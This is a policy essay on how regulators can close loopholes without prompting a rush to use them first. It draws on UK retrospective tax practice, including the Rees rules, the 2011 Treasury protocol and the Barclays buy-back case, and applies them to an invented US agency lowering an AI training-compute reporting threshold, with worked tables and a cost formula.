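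A regulator that lacks this evidence could collect it first, if it has the power to demand information. A confidential survey of planned training runs, like the one BIS sent to selected companies in January 2024, would show which runs could finish before an ordinary rule took effect. If none could, the regulator would not need to skip notice and could publish a proposal.

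## How the UK closes tax loopholes from the day of announcement

When British ministers find a tax loophole, they can consult on closing it without causing a rush to use it first. A minister announces the change, it applies to transactions from that day, and Parliament enacts it some months later. Companies can read and criticise the draft law, but they gain nothing by acting before it passes. A US agency that skips public comment because it fears such a rush may have to defend that decision in court.

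### A rule that applies before it is law

Suppose a minister announces on 1 March that a scheme will no longer save tax, and Parliament passes the law in July. If the law applied only from July, the announcement would alert companies to the scheme and leave them four months to use it. Applying the law from 1 March means that a company that uses the scheme in April will still owe the tax.

Advisers tell clients to hurry when a tax change will take effect only once it is enacted. In 2020 the government was about to change how inheritance tax applied to some trusts. In *Another fine mess* (2020), the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys told trustees to review their trusts urgently and consider acting before the bill became law, which could happen the following week.

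For changes in the annual Budget, the House of Commons can pass a resolution that gives a tax temporary legal force. If the resolution lapses before an Act follows, the UK Parliament's *Provisional Collection of Taxes Act 1968* requires the tax authority to repay any tax collected under it. A change announced at another time usually has no legal force until Parliament legislates. Companies comply because they expect the law to pass, which a government with a majority in the Commons can usually ensure.

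### The Rees rules

The conditions for backdating a tax law to the day it was announced developed from a dispute over a scheme involving commodity futures, which are contracts to trade goods at a later date. A taxpayer joined a partnership that made pairs of opposite bets on prices, so that it would lose on one and gain on the other. He had agreed in advance to leave after the loss and before the gain, and then set the loss against his other income. Joel Barnett, a Treasury minister in the Labour government, told the Commons on 12 July 1978 that three such schemes had put nearly £200 million of tax at stake (Hansard, 1978).

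Members largely agreed that the scheme had no merit, but they disagreed about when the law against it should take effect. The government had warned on 25 November 1977 that it would legislate, but it wanted the law to apply from 6 April 1976, almost 20 months before the warning. The Conservative opposition wanted it to apply only from the date of the warning. The Liberals wanted it to apply only from Budget day, 11 April 1978, because they thought a minister's written answer was no substitute for legislation.

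Geoffrey Howe, speaking for the Conservatives, relied on four conditions that his colleague Peter Rees had set out in committee:

- The government must give taxpayers a precise warning that it intends to legislate.
- It must immediately refer the problem to a committee of tax professionals and officials.
- If the committee can devise suitable wording, the government must publish the draft clauses at once.
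- It must include the change in the next Finance Bill, the annual bill of tax measures.

The last condition stops a government from leaving taxpayers under an open-ended threat. Howe applied it to another clause in the same bill, one backdated to an announcement of December 1976. The government had left that measure out of the 1977 Finance Bill, so he thought it had lost the right to use the December date.

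Barnett accepted all four conditions but argued that they would not stop the people who sold these schemes. The sellers kept other schemes in reserve and brought out the next when the government announced the end of one. If each law applied only from the date of the warning, every scheme would stay profitable until officials discovered it. Howe had objected when he opened the debate that if a government was willing to backdate laws further, taxpayers could not tell which lawful arrangements it might later attack.

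Both arguments are sound. Backdating a change to the day it was announced removes the advantage of rushing to use the loophole after the announcement, but people who used it earlier keep what they gained. To take away those earlier gains, a government has to change the law for people who had no warning.

### The Treasury's 2011 protocol

The rules in HM Treasury's *Tackling tax avoidance* (2011) replaced the Rees rules, according to a March 2013 report by the Tax Professionals' Forum, which monitors how ministers apply them. This protocol covers changes that ministers announce outside the Budget and that take effect before Parliament enacts them. Ministers will normally make such a change only if:

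- there would otherwise be a significant risk to public revenue
- significant new information has revealed the risk or its scale
- they expect an immediate change to prevent significant losses

A minister usually announces the change to Parliament in writing before 2 p.m. and must give enough technical detail to warn taxpayers clearly of what will change and when. HMRC, the tax authority, publishes draft clauses as soon as it can. If it can't publish them that day, a detailed technical note must accompany the announcement. The change then goes into the next available Finance Bill.

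The government takes comments only on whether the draft would achieve its purpose, not on whether to legislate, what kind of change to make or when it should begin. Ministers will consider consulting informally and in confidence beforehand, unless this might lead taxpayers to reposition, which the Treasury calls "forestalling". Comments on the draft could catch a drafting error like the one in the 2023 US chip rule, which did not clearly apply the reporting duty to servers, but they are less likely to change a mistaken policy.

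The protocol also requires ministers to confine the change to the risk they have identified, and backdating it to before the announcement must be "wholly exceptional". HMRC cannot treat a change in its own interpretation of the law as new information unless a court ruling prompted it. Under the same condition, an AI regulator could not ignore a known gap for a year, then reinterpret its rules and claim that the change was urgent.

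Eight professional bodies and firms responded to a draft of the protocol. Most thought it struck the right balance, though a minority wanted a tighter definition of "significant". The Treasury left the definition to ministers' judgement, but added the commitment on earlier dates, the 2 p.m. limit and the detailed explanation.

Ministers had already applied the criteria on 9 March 2011, two weeks before publishing the final version, to stop companies claiming tax relief twice on leased machinery. It is unclear how often they have used the protocol since. The Tax Professionals' Forum again considered unscheduled and retrospective changes in its 2015 review and made a recommendation on the protocol. The Forum's *Independent annual report* (2021) reprinted the protocol ten years after its adoption.

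### Barclays and the 88 days before the announcement

The government soon made one of its "wholly exceptional" changes. The market price of bonds that banks had sold later fell, so the banks could buy them back for less than they had borrowed. If a bank borrows £100 and cancels the debt for £70, its £30 gain is normally taxable. Special rules also impose tax when a company connected to the bank buys the debt. Barclays bought back its debt through an unconnected company to avoid the charge, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Tax Avoidance* (2012).

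On 5 December 2011, Barclays moved to buy back debt from an outstanding £3.7 billion, according to a Financial Times report quoted by the trade publication Tax Journal. On 27 February 2012, David Gauke, the Treasury minister responsible for tax, announced two changes. He did not name the bank in his statement (Gauke, 2012), but the press identified it at once.

| | Debt buy-back | Investment funds |
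|---|---|---|
| What the scheme did | Avoided tax on the profit from buying back debt | Reclaimed tax that nobody had paid |
| How the government blocked it | Through the 2012 Finance Bill | By regulations made that day |
| Applied from | 1 December 2011, 88 days before the announcement | 27 February 2012 |

The look-back date for the buy-back scheme was four days before Barclays' move, and the change covered any other company that had used a similar scheme since that date. HMRC gave people two weeks, until 12 March, to comment on the draft clauses.

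Reports differ on how much Barclays had to pay. Gauke put the tax at about £300 million from the buy-back and over half a billion from both schemes together. Taxation's *New rules leave Barclays £500m tax bill* (2012) attributed the whole sum to Barclays. But International Business Times reported that a source had told Reuters the sum covered all banks, and that Reuters estimated Barclays' own bill at about £120 million. City AM's *Barclays hit by crackdown* gave another Reuters estimate, that the bank had gained about £450 million. Corporation tax on that gain, at the 26% rate of the time, would have been £117 million, which fits the lower estimate of the bill. A tax bill of £300 million would imply a profit of about £1.15 billion.

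Gauke justified the earlier date by the amount at stake and the history of abuse. Parliament had blocked similar schemes in 2010, and ministers had said twice that they expected banks to pay tax on these profits. According to Tax Research UK's *HMRC will use retrospective legislation again* (2012), HMRC director Judith Knott later cited the amount, the warning and a breach of the banking code, and said HMRC would be willing to use retrospective legislation again.

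The warning would probably not have satisfied the Rees rules. Ministers had told banks what result they wanted, but do not seem to have said that a future law would be backdated. Barclays still had more warning than the data centres whose past business BIS called unlawful in 2026, because BIS's published advice had suggested that business was lawful.

The code provided weaker support. Banks that adopted it promised to follow the spirit of tax law as well as the letter, and Barclays insisted that it had done so. Nicholas Gardner, a lawyer at Ashurst, told Tax Journal (2012) that the code was too general to separate legitimate tax planning from avoidance.

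The government did not punish Barclays beyond collecting the tax. Gauke thought the damage to the bank's reputation was punishment enough, according to a Times report quoted in Tax Journal's *Press watch Barclays hits back over tax avoidance* (2012). But Tax Journal also reported that the bank complained to MPs that the government had singled it out.

 

That complaint matters because HMRC learned of the scheme from the bank. Barclays said it had disclosed the buy-back voluntarily, according to Hall (2012), in *'Highly abusive' tax loopholes closed after Barclays tried to avoid paying £500m*. *Taxation* reported that the bank had disclosed it under the UK's disclosure rules for avoidance schemes. If companies expect disclosure to lead to a backdated bill, a regulator will need to make disclosure compulsory to keep learning about loopholes.

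Gauke also warned that ministers would consider closing future schemes of these kinds "with full retrospective effect". This resembles Barnett's approach of 1978, except that Gauke gave warning. A bank that tried another buy-back scheme could no longer assume it would keep the tax it saved before HMRC discovered the scheme.

### The objection to retrospective rules

Tax and legal bodies mainly object that people cannot plan if a later law may change how their past actions are taxed. The Law Society told Parliament in 1978 that retrospective tax liabilities were wrong in principle. Yet it recommended that the commodity futures law apply from the date it was announced, so its objection was to going back further than that. After the Barclays case, Tax Journal's *Retrospective tax legislation* warned that even occasional retrospective changes could harm the UK's reputation as a place to do business.

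In *Retrospective legislation*, Glaser (2008), a technical director at the Chartered Institute of Taxation who was giving his own views, points out that courts already interpret tax law according to its purpose. He argues that a backdated law therefore adds nothing if the purpose was clear, and makes taxpayers pay for the government's poor drafting if it wasn't.

Ministers usually defend backdated tax changes by arguing that other taxpayers would otherwise bear the cost. In 1987 the government reversed a court ruling that had exempted UK partners in a Jersey partnership from UK tax. Norman Lamont, a Treasury minister, said that refunds for the previous six years could cost £100 million (Hansard, 1987). More than 15,000 partners could have claimed the exemption, but as far as officials knew only three partnerships had. Lamont argued that the law would deny the others a windfall without giving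 them an unexpected bill, and he exempted the taxpayer who had won the case. His argument is persuasive about people who had always paid the tax, but it doesn't apply to a bank that had arranged its affairs to avoid it.

European human rights law forbids governments from creating crimes or increasing criminal penalties retrospectively, but it leaves more room for backdated taxes. Glaser describes a case in which building societies lost at the European Court of Human Rights partly because they had known that Parliament would probably act against them. According to an MP quoted by ContractorCalculator, the High Court in London also upheld a 2008 tax law that applied back to 1987, finding it proportionate.

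A law can also take account of the past without changing past obligations. Glaser cites a tax on assets that people had given away but still used. The tax took account of gifts made up to 18 years earlier, but Parliament's human rights committee did not consider it truly retrospective, because people owed it only if they did something further after it began.

### What a look-back date can recover from an AI developer

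An AI regulator could use a look-back date in the same way. For example, it could announce in March that developers have until September to report every training run they begin after the announcement. The regulator should penalise developers only for missing the September deadline, since they had no duty to report earlier. It should also tell them in March which records to keep, or some will be unable to work out how much compute they used.

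The announcement has to be precise enough for developers to know what to record. For example, the regulator could say that "computation that another company uses to generate your training data will count from today", rather than that it "will act against attempts to avoid the threshold". The regulator should also commit to a date on which the announcement will lapse if no rule has followed, as Howe wanted for tax changes.

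Few AI regulators can promise as credibly as a British minister that a rule will apply from the day it is announced. A California legislator can propose an earlier effective date for a bill but cannot guarantee the votes. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that federal agencies need clear authority from Congress to make retroactive rules. A duty to file future reports about earlier training runs would probably count as prospective, but a developer might challenge it.

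HMRC can collect tax a year late with interest and recover most of what it lost, but a late report on a training run can lose much of its value. Officials can still learn from a report filed in September how large a run was and what tests the developer performed, but they can't use it to intervene in a run that ended in May. If officials need to know about runs before they begin, the duty to notify them has to apply from the day it is announced.

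The method fails even more badly when a rule is meant to prevent a release. A later rule can make a developer withdraw a model from its own servers, but users may already have done harm with it. Published weights cannot be recalled at all. A regulator could threaten to charge developers for releases made after the announcement, but the money would not undo the damage, and a charge high enough to deter a large company might count as a retrospective penalty. To stop such a release, the regulator needs a rule that is legally binding on the day it is announced.

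## One loophole-closing change made by five procedures

A look-back date removes the advantage of starting a training run early, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a model before the rule takes effect. Other procedures have different weaknesses, and a regulator must choose one before it knows how developers will react. Economists have worked out when people should get time to adjust to a new law, and political scientists have tested whether consultation makes people more willing to accept one. Neither group was writing about AI, so the second half of this section applies their arguments to an invented case in which a US agency lowers a reporting threshold.

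### The argument for leaving no time

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that the risk of a change in the law is much like other business risks, and that markets seem to handle it more efficiently than governments do. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, explains why, using floods as an example. If the government pays for flood damage, people build too much on flood plains, because they keep the profits from building there without bearing the flood losses. A government that delays new rules or exempts existing projects similarly leads companies to invest too much in whatever the law is likely to restrict.

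Suppose a regulator always takes five months to close a gap and then exempts every run that has already finished. AI developers who know this have a good reason to look for gaps, because they can count on using any gap they find for five months. If the regulator closed gaps at once, looking for them would not be worth the effort. A policy of acting quickly therefore discourages developers from looking for gaps even before the regulator changes any rule.

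Developers might object that they relied on the old threshold. Kaplow considers this kind of argument circular, because whether companies can reasonably expect time to adjust depends on whether governments usually give it. He also points out that large companies with many shareholders can bear the risk of legal change fairly easily, which is true of some AI developers but not of a startup that has spent most of its money on one training run.

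The argument's weak point is its assumption that the new rule is good. Kaplow acknowledges this, noting that the ideal delay for a harmful reform is infinite. A regulator that has consulted nobody is less able to tell whether its change is harmful. He replies that a government that is right more often than wrong will still improve companies' incentives on average, though by less. This is a fair defence of a general policy of prompt action, but it doesn't justify leaving a mistake in a rule when a month of comments would have revealed it.

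Other scholars defend giving relief even when the reform is sound. *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* argues that governments should sometimes let people keep to an old rule, because adjusting to the new one costs money and brings only the benefit beyond what compliance with the old rule already provides. *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* concludes that guaranteeing grandfathering is the efficient policy for some tax changes. These arguments are stronger for a factory that would need new equipment than for a developer that has to fill in a report.

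Kaplow's argument also supports secrecy less than it first seems to. He assumes that companies know in advance how the government will treat past investments, since otherwise the policy could not influence their investment decisions. A regulator could make look-back dates its standing policy and then consult for as long as it liked, because developers would have no grace period to exploit. To justify secrecy, the regulator needs a further reason, such as harm that developers could do during the consultation and no later duty could undo.

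### The argument for asking first

Developers know how many runs they are planning near a threshold, how they count the operations, and how long a report would take to prepare. A regulator can guess at these things but will sometimes be wrong. Brookings' *Notice and comment and business regulation in the developing world* lists avoiding obvious errors as one of the main benefits of publishing a draft. Companies will be less helpful about gaps they profit from, as with the A800 chip, though a competitor or an academic may point out those gaps.

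Consultation may also make a rule more legitimate. *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) describes three theories of how. Outside groups that take part can watch the agency and alert others if it behaves badly. Their arguments may also improve the rule. Finally, people who think a procedure was fair may accept a result they dislike.

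To test this, Beyers and Arras gave 2,138 Belgian citizens and about 220 company leaders a newspaper article about a fictitious European rule requiring organic packaging for all food. The article's five versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted. Participants rated the procedure and the rule separately. The table shows their average ratings of the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
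|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who wanted to respond | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and citizen groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens thought no better of an agency that had consulted only businesses than of one that had consulted nobody. Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, but their ratings are less reliable because only 4.4% of those invited took part.

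Ratings of the rule itself hardly depended on whom the agency had consulted, which is less encouraging for supporters of consultation. Right-wing citizens, who liked the rule least, accepted it more readily if they approved of the procedure. But the causation may partly run the other way, since people who find a rule acceptable may judge the procedure more favorably.

Companies' behavior matters more than their opinion of an article. *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies* describes Malesky and Taussig's field experiment in Vietnam, in which some firms could comment on draft regulations. Those firms' opinion of the government's regulatory authority improved more than that of other firms. They were also more likely to let government-affiliated auditors into their factories and complied better with the rules once the auditors were inside.

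A sceptic could answer that a large AI developer has lawyers and will decide whether to comply based on the penalties. The effect may also fade. The Living Library's *Do Open Comment Processes Increase Regulatory Compliance?* cites an experiment in which people who had taken part in an open comment process followed the rules at first but then lapsed faster than others.

Even so, an AI regulator has good reason to want developers' cooperation, because reporting depends on each developer counting its own operations honestly, and a small agency cannot recount them all. Brookings makes a similar point about developing countries, where regulators cannot keep pace with industry and depend on voluntary compliance. Nobody appears to have tested whether the Vietnamese result also holds for a few rich AI companies.

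### Inside access, capture and emergencies

Secret rules usually leak to someone. Kaplow mentions that some firms might learn of a coming change before the public does and act on it. A developer with friends in the agency could start its training run while its competitors waited. Publishing a proposal gives every developer the same information on the same day.

However, a public consultation gives large companies other advantages. They can pay people to write comments and attend meetings, and according to Beyers and Arras, consultations mostly attract specialised business interests. Rasmussen and Reher (2022) found in survey experiments in the UK, the United States and Germany that a government gains less legitimacy from consulting groups when some types of group participate more than others. A regulator that merely opens a comment page may therefore get detailed criticism from the largest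 developers without gaining much legitimacy with anyone else.

The largest developers would probably ask for an exemption for finished runs, since they have the most. Kaplow points out that grandfathering can leave existing firms better off than if the rule had never changed, because the rule holds back their new competitors. He also warns that deciding such questions case by case invites expensive lobbying. The regulator could avoid much of this lobbying by deciding once, for all future changes, whether finished runs count.

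Acting in secret would not prevent capture. Companies that cannot comment in public can still call officials, and nobody else will know what they said. The results from Belgium suggest that a standing panel of large and small developers, independent researchers and consumer groups would be a better remedy, though the regulator could not show the panel a secret rule without risking a leak.

The other long-term danger is that claims of emergency become routine. Kaplow observes of transition policy that if a government keeps promising one thing and doing another, people will eventually expect what it does. If an agency promises to consult but skips consultation whenever it fears a rush, developers will learn to expect sudden rules. They may then hurry their training runs at every rumour, or tell the agency less about their plans in case it reacts with another emergency rule. A later administration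 could also cite the agency's emergency rules as precedent for repealing the reporting duty overnight.

The agency could reply that emergencies happen and it should not give up a useful power because a successor might misuse it. This is reasonable if the agency publishes narrow conditions for using the power before it needs to use it. For example, it could promise to skip prior comment only when a developer could do something irreversible before an ordinary rule took effect.

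### The invented case

Suppose a US agency has clear authority from Congress to collect reports on training runs. A developer must notify the agency before starting any run of more than 10^26 operations and send it safety test results before releasing the model. The agency discovers that some developers are producing models as capable as those the rule was meant to cover while keeping the operations they count below 10^26. It decides to lower the threshold to 3 × 10^25.

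This is a plausible reason for a cut of that size. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while the agency is lowering its threshold only 3.3-fold.

One of the developers has 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is about what an H100 achieves at 40% of its full speed. The whole cluster performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so a run takes

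time = operations ÷ (4 × 10^19)

| Size of run | Seconds | Days | Runs the developer can finish in 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 750,000 | about 9 | 6 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1,500,000 | about 17 | 3 |
| 10^26 | 2,500,000 | about 29 | 2 |

A 60-day comment period is therefore long enough for the developer to finish any run that the new threshold would affect, and usually several, if its chips are free and it has already designed the model and prepared the data. If it has not done that preparation, it might spend most of the 60 days on it.

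Smaller developers could do much less with the same warning, because a run of 6 × 10^25 operations takes 174 days on 10,000 chips. The largest developers are therefore best able to use public notice, even though it gives every developer the same information.

### Does hurrying pay?

Finishing a run early lets the developer avoid reporting it only if the new rule excludes completed runs. Suppose the developer hears of the proposal, rushes through a run of 6 × 10^25 in 17 days, and the rule takes effect some months later. If the rule covers completed runs, the developer must still report this one. It has only delayed the report, and may have made mistakes in its haste.

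If the rule exempts completed runs, the developer never has to report this one, and it can keep training more exempt models until the rule takes effect. Kaplow warns that combining delay with grandfathering encourages companies to speed up new investments so that they qualify for the old treatment. An agency that plans to grandfather completed runs therefore creates the rush that it might later cite as a reason for secrecy.

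Even if the rule covers completed runs, a developer could avoid the duty to submit test results before release by publishing its model's weights before the rule takes effect.

Covering every completed run automatically would also be a mistake. Kaplow distinguishes between a harm that existed all along and one that arises because circumstances have changed. If a product turns out to have always been dangerous, applying a new rule to past sales gives companies a reason to look for such dangers early. But if the product is harmful only because it interferes with a technology invented later, there was nothing wrong with the earlier sales.

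The same distinction applies to the invented threshold. If the agency has learned that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations were always more dangerous than it believed, it should ask for reports on the old ones too. If it is lowering the threshold because better algorithms now get more out of the same computation, it should cover only runs that begin after its announcement. A model trained with that much computation several years ago is probably less capable than a new one, so a report on it would be of little use.

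### Running the change through the procedures

The table assumes that the agency takes 60 days to answer comments under the full procedure and 15 days under the short one, and gives 30 days of lead time in both. The days for repositioning are counted from publication and matter most if the rule exempts completed runs.

| Procedure | Days left for repositioning | Days developers are bound before the agency answers their comments | How the agency corrects errors | Legal risk |
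|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full notice and comment | 150 | 0 | Before the rule binds | Low |
| 30-day short form | 75 | 0 | Before the rule binds, with less time to find them | Low to moderate |
| Interim final rule that expires after 180 days | 0 | Up to 180 | In the final rule, or by letting the interim rule lapse | High |
| Proposal with a look-back date | 0 for runs, 150 for releases | 0, apart from keeping records | Before the first reports are due | Moderate |
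| Formula or anti-avoidance clause adopted earlier | 0 under the clause; known dates under a formula | 0 | By amending the formula, or by reversing a single decision under the clause | Low for a formula, moderate for a clause |

**Full notice and comment.** The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments for 60 days, answers them by day 120, and binds developers from day 150. It would probably learn about obvious mistakes within the first weeks. For example, if its draft accidentally required a separate report each time a developer restarted a failed run, every developer would have a reason to object. But the procedure is slow compared with the technology. Heim and Koessler recommend that officials examine whether a threshold needs changing at least every couple of months, and at that pace two more reviews would come due before the first change took effect.

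**The 30-day short form** halves the comment period and has the agency answer comments quickly, which cuts the total to 75 days. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for a comment period, although a court might think 30 days too short for a complicated rule. The shorter procedure would barely inconvenience the developers most able to rush, since one with 100,000 chips could still finish four runs of 6 × 10^25 in 75 days. It would prevent such a run only for developers with between about 12,000 and 23,000 chips, who could finish in 150 days but not in 75.

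Under **an interim final rule with an expiry date**, the new threshold binds on the day of publication, the agency takes comments for 60 days, and the rule lapses on day 180 unless a final rule has replaced it. The expiry date gives officials a deadline for answering comments, which agencies often leave unanswered when they have no deadline. Even with an expiry date, the agency must show good cause for skipping prior comment, as the Tennessee Gas Pipeline case showed.

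An expiry date can also lead developers to change their timing. A developer that doubts the agency will finish the permanent rule in time might delay a run from day 170 to day 181, when the interim rule has expired. The agency can discourage this by proposing both rules on the same day and including a clause in the permanent one that covers any run begun in the gap between them. The length of the interim rule also matters, because 60 days would leave officials no time to use the comments and two years would let them put off reading them.

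The agency could limit the harm from mistakes by asking for less at first. Kaplow argues that putting most of a reform into effect at once is often better than delaying all of it, because the last part usually adds the least benefit. The interim rule might require only a one-page notification with the size and dates of the run, and leave the detailed questions to the final rule. This would not help if the agency mainly wanted to see test results before a release.

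Officials should also be ready to revise the rule in response to comments. The Duke Center for International Development warns that firms may feel ignored if their comments appear to have no effect, which can provoke a backlash and reduce the government's legitimacy. This risk is probably greater when the rule is already in force, because companies will suspect that the agency has made up its mind.

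**A proposal with a look-back date** adapts the UK protocol for tax changes. On day 0 the agency proposes the new threshold and warns that it will cover every run begun on or after that day. It takes comments as usual, issues the final rule on day 120 and requires the first reports on day 150. A developer that starts a run on day 10 and finishes on day 27 must still report it, so the warning doesn't help it avoid the duty. If the agency decides from the comments that 3 × 10^25 is too low, it can raise the number before anyone has filed an unnecessary report.

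The agency would need to define when a run begins, because developers will disagree about whether small preparatory experiments count. It would also receive no advance notifications or test results for the first 150 days. The legal risk is moderate because a developer might claim the rule is retroactive.

**A formula adopted earlier.** A year or two earlier, before any trouble arose, the agency could have consulted on how the threshold should move. Suppose it had then adopted a schedule that lowers the threshold by a fifth every quarter. Starting from 10^26, the threshold would reach 3.3 × 10^25 after five quarters and 2.6 × 10^25 after six. Developers would know every date in advance, but each step would give few of them a reason to hurry. The first step, for example, would affect only runs between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26.

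This schedule can easily go wrong if algorithms improve faster or slower than the agency expected, so it would need a review date. A self-adjusting threshold tied to the largest known run would not have produced the cut the agency wants, because it rises as developers train larger models. The workload would also be hard to plan for. Kumar and Manning give a 90% interval of 6 to 35 new models a year for a threshold at one tenth of the largest run. They also note that the database they use lags behind releases by some months, so an agency relying on public data would often be using an outdated figure for the largest run.

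**An anti-avoidance clause adopted earlier.** The agency could also have adopted a general clause that counts operations toward the threshold if a developer arranged its work mainly to keep them out of the count. If the agency discovered such an arrangement, it could apply the clause to that developer without making a new rule. The clause would cover the arrangement from the beginning, so the developer could not gain by hurrying.

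In the invented case, the clause may be better than lowering the threshold, because the agency is worried about developers that avoid reporting runs it meant to cover. A threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations would also cover a small company that honestly trains a model with 5 × 10^25, but the clause would not. If the agency wants to know about all models of that size, however, it has to lower the threshold.

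The clause is vaguer than a numerical threshold, and officials would have to prove why a developer organised its work as it did. To reduce the uncertainty, the agency could let developers ask in advance whether an arrangement counts and promise an answer within ten working days. It should publish its answers without naming the companies, or the developers that ask most often will understand the clause better than their competitors. After a first decision against a developer, it could require only that the developer file the missing report, since courts are reluctant to let agencies punish a company that had no fair warning.

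### A break-even rule for skipping notice

An agency that is still considering a surprise can compare what notice would cost with what surprise would cost. It should skip notice only if

p × H > (e × c × d) + (q × K)

where

- p is the chance that notice causes developers to reposition, and H is the harm if they do
- e is the chance that the rule contains a serious error that prior comments would have caught, c is what the error costs each day, and d is the number of days until the agency corrects it
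- q is the chance of losing in court because the agency skipped notice, and K is the cost of losing

Two examples with invented numbers show how the answer can change. In the first, the rule only requires reports and covers completed runs. In the second, a developer is about to publish a finished model's weights, and the new rule would require the developer to submit test results first.

| | Reports only | Release of weights |
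|---|---|---|
| Chance of repositioning (p) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harm from repositioning (H) | $2 million | $40 million |
| Chance of a serious error (e) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Daily cost of the error (c) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Days until correction (d) | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of losing in court (q) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Cost of losing (K) | $4 million | $4 million |
| **Expected cost of notice** | **$0.6 million** | **$20 million** |
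| **Expected cost of surprise** | **$5 million** | **$3.8 million** |

The agency should give notice under the first set of numbers but not under the second. The error is equally likely and equally expensive in both. The chance of losing in court is lower in the second because the agency can point to a particular release and explain why nobody could reverse it, but most of the difference comes from the harm. In the reports-only case, H would have to exceed about $16.7 million to justify acting without notice.

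The agency can also change the answer by correcting mistakes faster. If it could fix an error within 30 days instead of 150, the expected cost of surprise in the reports-only case would fall from $5 million to $2.6 million, and H would have to exceed only about $8.7 million. An agency that never reads comments on its interim rules should therefore be much more reluctant to issue them.

The left side of the formula should include only harm that the agency could not prevent by other means. A look-back date would remove most of the $0.6 million in the reports-only case, which further weakens the argument for surprise there, but it would do nothing about the published weights. The agency should also allow for leaks. If there is a 40% chance that the developer hears about a secret rule in time to publish first, surprise prevents only 60% of the $20 million in expected harm, or $12 million. This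 is still well above the $3.8 million that surprise would cost.

These numbers would all be hard to estimate, and officials who have already decided to act could choose a value of H that justifies their decision. They should write down their estimates before choosing a procedure and publish them with the rule, so that others can check them against what developers did. The estimates should also include the harm to later rules, because each time the agency claims an emergency that turns out not to have been one, developers and judges will have more reason to doubt the next claim.
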